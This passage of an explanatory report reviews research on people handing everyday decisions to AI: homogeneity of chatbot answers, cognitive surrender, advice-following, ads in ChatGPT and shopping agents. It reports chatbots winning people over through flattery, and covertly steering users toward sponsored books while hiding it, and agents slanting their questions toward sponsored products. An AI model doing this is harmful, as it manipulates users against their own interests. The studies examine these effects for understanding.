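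Roose divided the work similarly on *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), his book about the race to build superhuman AI. According to AI Apps for Authors, which summarized a Wired article, he built a team of Claude agents to edit the book but wrote every word himself.

Roose has recently warned about more serious dangers. In an October interview for CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026), he described AI systems as "very intelligent, charming sociopaths". *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026) reports that the two hosts intend to take seriously the catastrophic risks that AI lab employees warn about, while resisting journalism that leaves room only for panic. These remarks are more about what AI might do than about what people hand over to it, though its charm could also make people more willing to defer.

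Roose still believes, much as he did in *Futureproof*, that people should keep the choices and abilities that matter to them, but he has become more willing to hand over the rest. In 2022 he urged people to examine even their route to work for signs of an app's influence, but by late 2024 he was consulting AI on everyday decisions almost by reflex and finding it "incredibly useful".

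## How the conclusions have held up in later trials and studies

### Joanna Stern's year with AI

Joanna Stern, a technology journalist who spent 12 years at The Wall Street Journal, tried a much longer experiment similar to Hill's. Throughout 2025 she used AI in as much of her work and family life as she could, and she described the experience in *I Am Not a Robot* (2026).

Stern told McKinsey's *Author Talks* that she benefited from a bracelet that listened to her all day, transcribed what it heard and reminded her of things she had said she would do. In exchange, its maker, which Amazon later bought, got a record of her life. Her family rode around Phoenix in driverless Waymo cars for a week, and her four-year-old fell asleep within five minutes of getting in. Laundry was the chore she most wanted to give up, but the robot she found could fold only T-shirts and might take several minutes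 to get one into position.

AI was often right about Stern's illnesses and her son's rash, though she still thinks people need a doctor's opinion. It was wrong about her son's praying mantis. In Next Big Idea Club's *A Journalist Let AI Run Her Life for a Year*, she recalled that ChatGPT said the insect was turning brown because it was pregnant. The mantis died a few days later, and her son learned to question the answers he got.

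McKinsey's interviewer asked Stern what she now refuses to outsource, and she named her haircut, because AI always "comes up with a terrible idea". When she asked AI for something really crazy to do, it suggested a tattoo, and she struggled with whether to get one. She said her life "would have been destroyed" if she had agreed to everything, and that she would have lost her marriage and her job if AI had answered every text and email.

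Stern's verdict is much harsher than Hill's, which was that AI made no terrible mistakes. Stern is guessing about what would have happened, since she set limits to prevent it, but she also gave AI more chances to do damage. Hill mostly asked about meals, clothes and paint, where a bad choice does little harm. Hill and Stern agree about messages, which went badly for Hill after only a few.

Stern advises people to sketch their own answer before asking AI because she thinks they will lose the ability to think if they stop doing it, which is much like Roose's point about weightlifting. The sketch also gives people a record of what they wanted before the chatbot answered, a benefit Stern doesn't mention. In preference mapping, people have to reconstruct this from memory.

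In *I trusted AI with daily decisions* (2026), a Christian Science Monitor reporter let ChatGPT plan almost everything for a week. The reporter hadn't told ChatGPT what mattered to them, so it had to guess, and it favored comfortable, inward activities. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, recommended that people "get to know their own mind". Roose gave his Sydney audience nearly the same advice.

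### Are chatbots making choices more alike?

Stern said she didn't want a bob, the cut ChatGPT had chosen for Hill. Hill had better evidence than two haircuts that AI advice makes people more alike. She told Fresh Air about an experiment in which judges rated short stories written with and without ChatGPT's help. The stories written with ChatGPT got better ratings individually, but the unassisted writers were more creative as a group because those using ChatGPT converged on the same ideas. The 1,000 painted offices followed the same pattern.

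In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in the chatbots themselves. They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. To compare the answers' meanings, they converted each answer into a list of numbers and measured how close the lists were. Answers from different models were 71% to 82% similar on average. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river.

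Those percentages overstate how similar the answers are. Two answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with genuinely different ideas still scored above 80%. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. But Jiang and colleagues didn't give the same requests to people, so their data can't show how much more alike chatbots' answers are than people's.

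Schaeffer and colleagues also found that river metaphors were common in their own test. Of the 750 metaphors about time they collected from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety. That is encouraging for Roose's idea of a setting that counters the statistical average, although a more varied answer isn't necessarily closer to what a particular person likes.

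Hill might also have hoped to escape the average by asking another chatbot. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, tested how much difference that makes, using 18 models and 279 requests. They calculated

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within),

where each D is the average difference between two answers. D_random compares answers picked at random from all the requests, D_between compares two models' answers to the same request, and D_within compares one model's answers to the same request. If N is 1, asking a second chatbot gives no more variety than asking the first one again. For overall meaning, N was (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.9. For one measure of shared wording it was only 0.34. A second chatbot therefore mostly offers similar ideas in different words.

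Qiu and colleagues also compared models released from 2024 to 2026. On most measures that changed, each model became more repetitive, while different models became less alike. The repetition matters more for Hill's complaint if many people use the same chatbot.

The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* describes Moot, an app in which five AI personas debate a user's life choices and vote. If all five run on similar models, a unanimous vote may be little more reliable than a single chatbot's answer.

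### How readily people defer

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied how often people hand over their judgment to AI in ordinary use. The researchers, including some at Anthropic, had Claude classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. Each risk was severe in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

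Some users sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that people had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. They consider this a minimum, because someone who regrets taking advice may never return to tell the chatbot. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with at least a moderate risk. People's satisfaction at the time is therefore a poor guide to whether they should have deferred to the AI.

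Most of Hill's week would hardly count in this study, since choosing paint doesn't put anyone's values at stake, though the messages in her name might. The researchers also don't count lost skills unless people need them to see the world accurately or act on their values. For example, they wouldn't count someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The low rates therefore don't cover Hill's worry about finding her way around town.

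Experiments show more directly how easily people accept a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave, researchers at the Wharton School, gave 359 people seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set up to randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

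Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half the questions. When it was wrong, those who had consulted it followed it 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting AI's answer without thinking it through. But the 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have made the same mistake alone. Participants without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Among participants with access to it, accuracy fell 14.3 points to 31.5% when the chatbot was wrong and rose to 71.0% when it was right.

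Based on these numbers, if the chatbot is right with probability p, people with access to it should get 71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) percent of the questions right. That is better than they do alone if p is above about 0.36. Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time would therefore leave people slightly better off on average on these questions, if they kept consulting it as often. But the questions were unusually hard for people, and the same calculation can't be done for a choice like a haircut, which has no correct answer.

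In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave made some participants more careful by paying them 20 cents for correct answers and telling them at once whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% among the others, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that feedback made an even bigger difference. People answered science and logic questions, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. Those who learned the right answer after each conversation came to trust a reliable chatbot 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the reliable one. Flattery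 was the tactic most closely associated with persuading people, which makes Hill's "personal hype man" look less harmless.

Many of Hill's choices, such as her haircut, resemble the condition without feedback.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such advice improves people's lives. The trial, run at the UK AI Security Institute, randomly assigned 2,302 people to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a health, career or relationship problem or hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, which suggests that people are rather quick to say they followed advice. The advice gave no lasting benefit to well-being beyond that of chatting about hobbies, which fits Hill's verdict of "meh" a year earlier.

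A program designed to help may do a little better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomized trial at several universities in which students using an AI well-being program became slightly less lonely than a control group over six weeks and felt a stronger sense of belonging. Both effects were 0.04 or less on a standardized scale, too small for most students to notice.

There is still little evidence about drift itself. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of repeated conversations with a chatbot, people became only slightly more inclined to take its advice from one session to the next. Versions that used personal information started out with less influence than the ordinary version. Luettgau and colleagues found the reverse: personal information raised the share of people who followed advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Roose's belief that people lower their guard for personal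 advice may therefore hold only in some settings.

### Advertising in chatbots

The Hard Fork host who expected advertisers to reach chatbots was right. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a U.S. test starting February 9 for adults on the free and Go plans. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google also shows ads in its AI search answers, and *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) reported that its Gemini chatbot is next to get them.

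Most ChatGPT answers still come without ads. *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries* (Rijo, 2026) reported in August that ads appeared on 4.47% of American queries in data from the marketing firm Adthena. Retail's share of the ads was well above its share of the queries, so someone asking what to buy is more likely than average to see an ad.

The host had also predicted that advertisers would pay to influence the answers, but OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". Before the ads launched, MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* reported that the company planned to label them and put them below the answer. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply and a separate one uses the conversation to find a suitable ad.

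Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what could happen without that separation. They had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. Afterward, they asked participants whether they had noticed any steering and which books it had favored. The last column shows the average share of those guesses that were right, counting anyone who noticed nothing as zero.

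| How the researchers promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine put them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

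The chatbot's own words made a large difference, while position made little. The warning and labels lowered the rate by less than six points, which wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI's promise therefore matters much more than the label on the ad, though the label is the part a user can see.

When offered a dollar in exchange for their book, participants were about as likely to keep the book whether or not the chatbot had pushed it. When they learned about the steering, the share keeping it fell by only about five points. People can be content with a choice they were steered toward, as Roose was with "Margaritaville". But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest, while a company that pays for persuasion may be selling something people have good reason to avoid.

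### Agents that shop

Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 23% of American consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. That can include people who took an AI's advice and then bought the item themselves, so the figure doesn't show how many let an agent complete the purchase. Of the machines Stern described to McKinsey, the driverless car came closest to acting without her.

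*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports an experiment on how AI agents choose products when they shop. The researchers varied prices, ratings, labels and positions on the page, using nearly 4,000 sets of products in each main test. By their August 2025 estimates, if an agent were equally likely to choose either of two products, adding the store's "Overall Pick" label to one would raise its chance of being chosen to about 87%. Adding a "Sponsored" label, which marks an advertisement, would lower it to about 43%.

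Position mattered too. In September, moving one of two evenly matched products to the top row would have raised its chance of being chosen to about 66%. Telling the agent to ignore position weakened this effect but didn't remove it. When the researchers also told it to put price first, the "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance only to about 57%, compared with 90% under the default instructions. So an agent can follow a clear preference, but the shopper has to know she has one and state it.

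An agent can also steer a shopper through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this in 40 simulated shopping cases. The agent chose the sponsored product 40% of the time with neutral questions and 70% of the time with a question slanted toward that product's strengths. The slanted question led to a worse choice in 12 cases and a better one in none. For example, if a sponsored laptop has a long battery life but is heavy, the agent could ask how long the battery must last and never mention weight. The shoppers were simulated, so real people might have brought up weight themselves. But someone who hadn't thought about it would have little reason to be suspicious, because the battery question is sensible.
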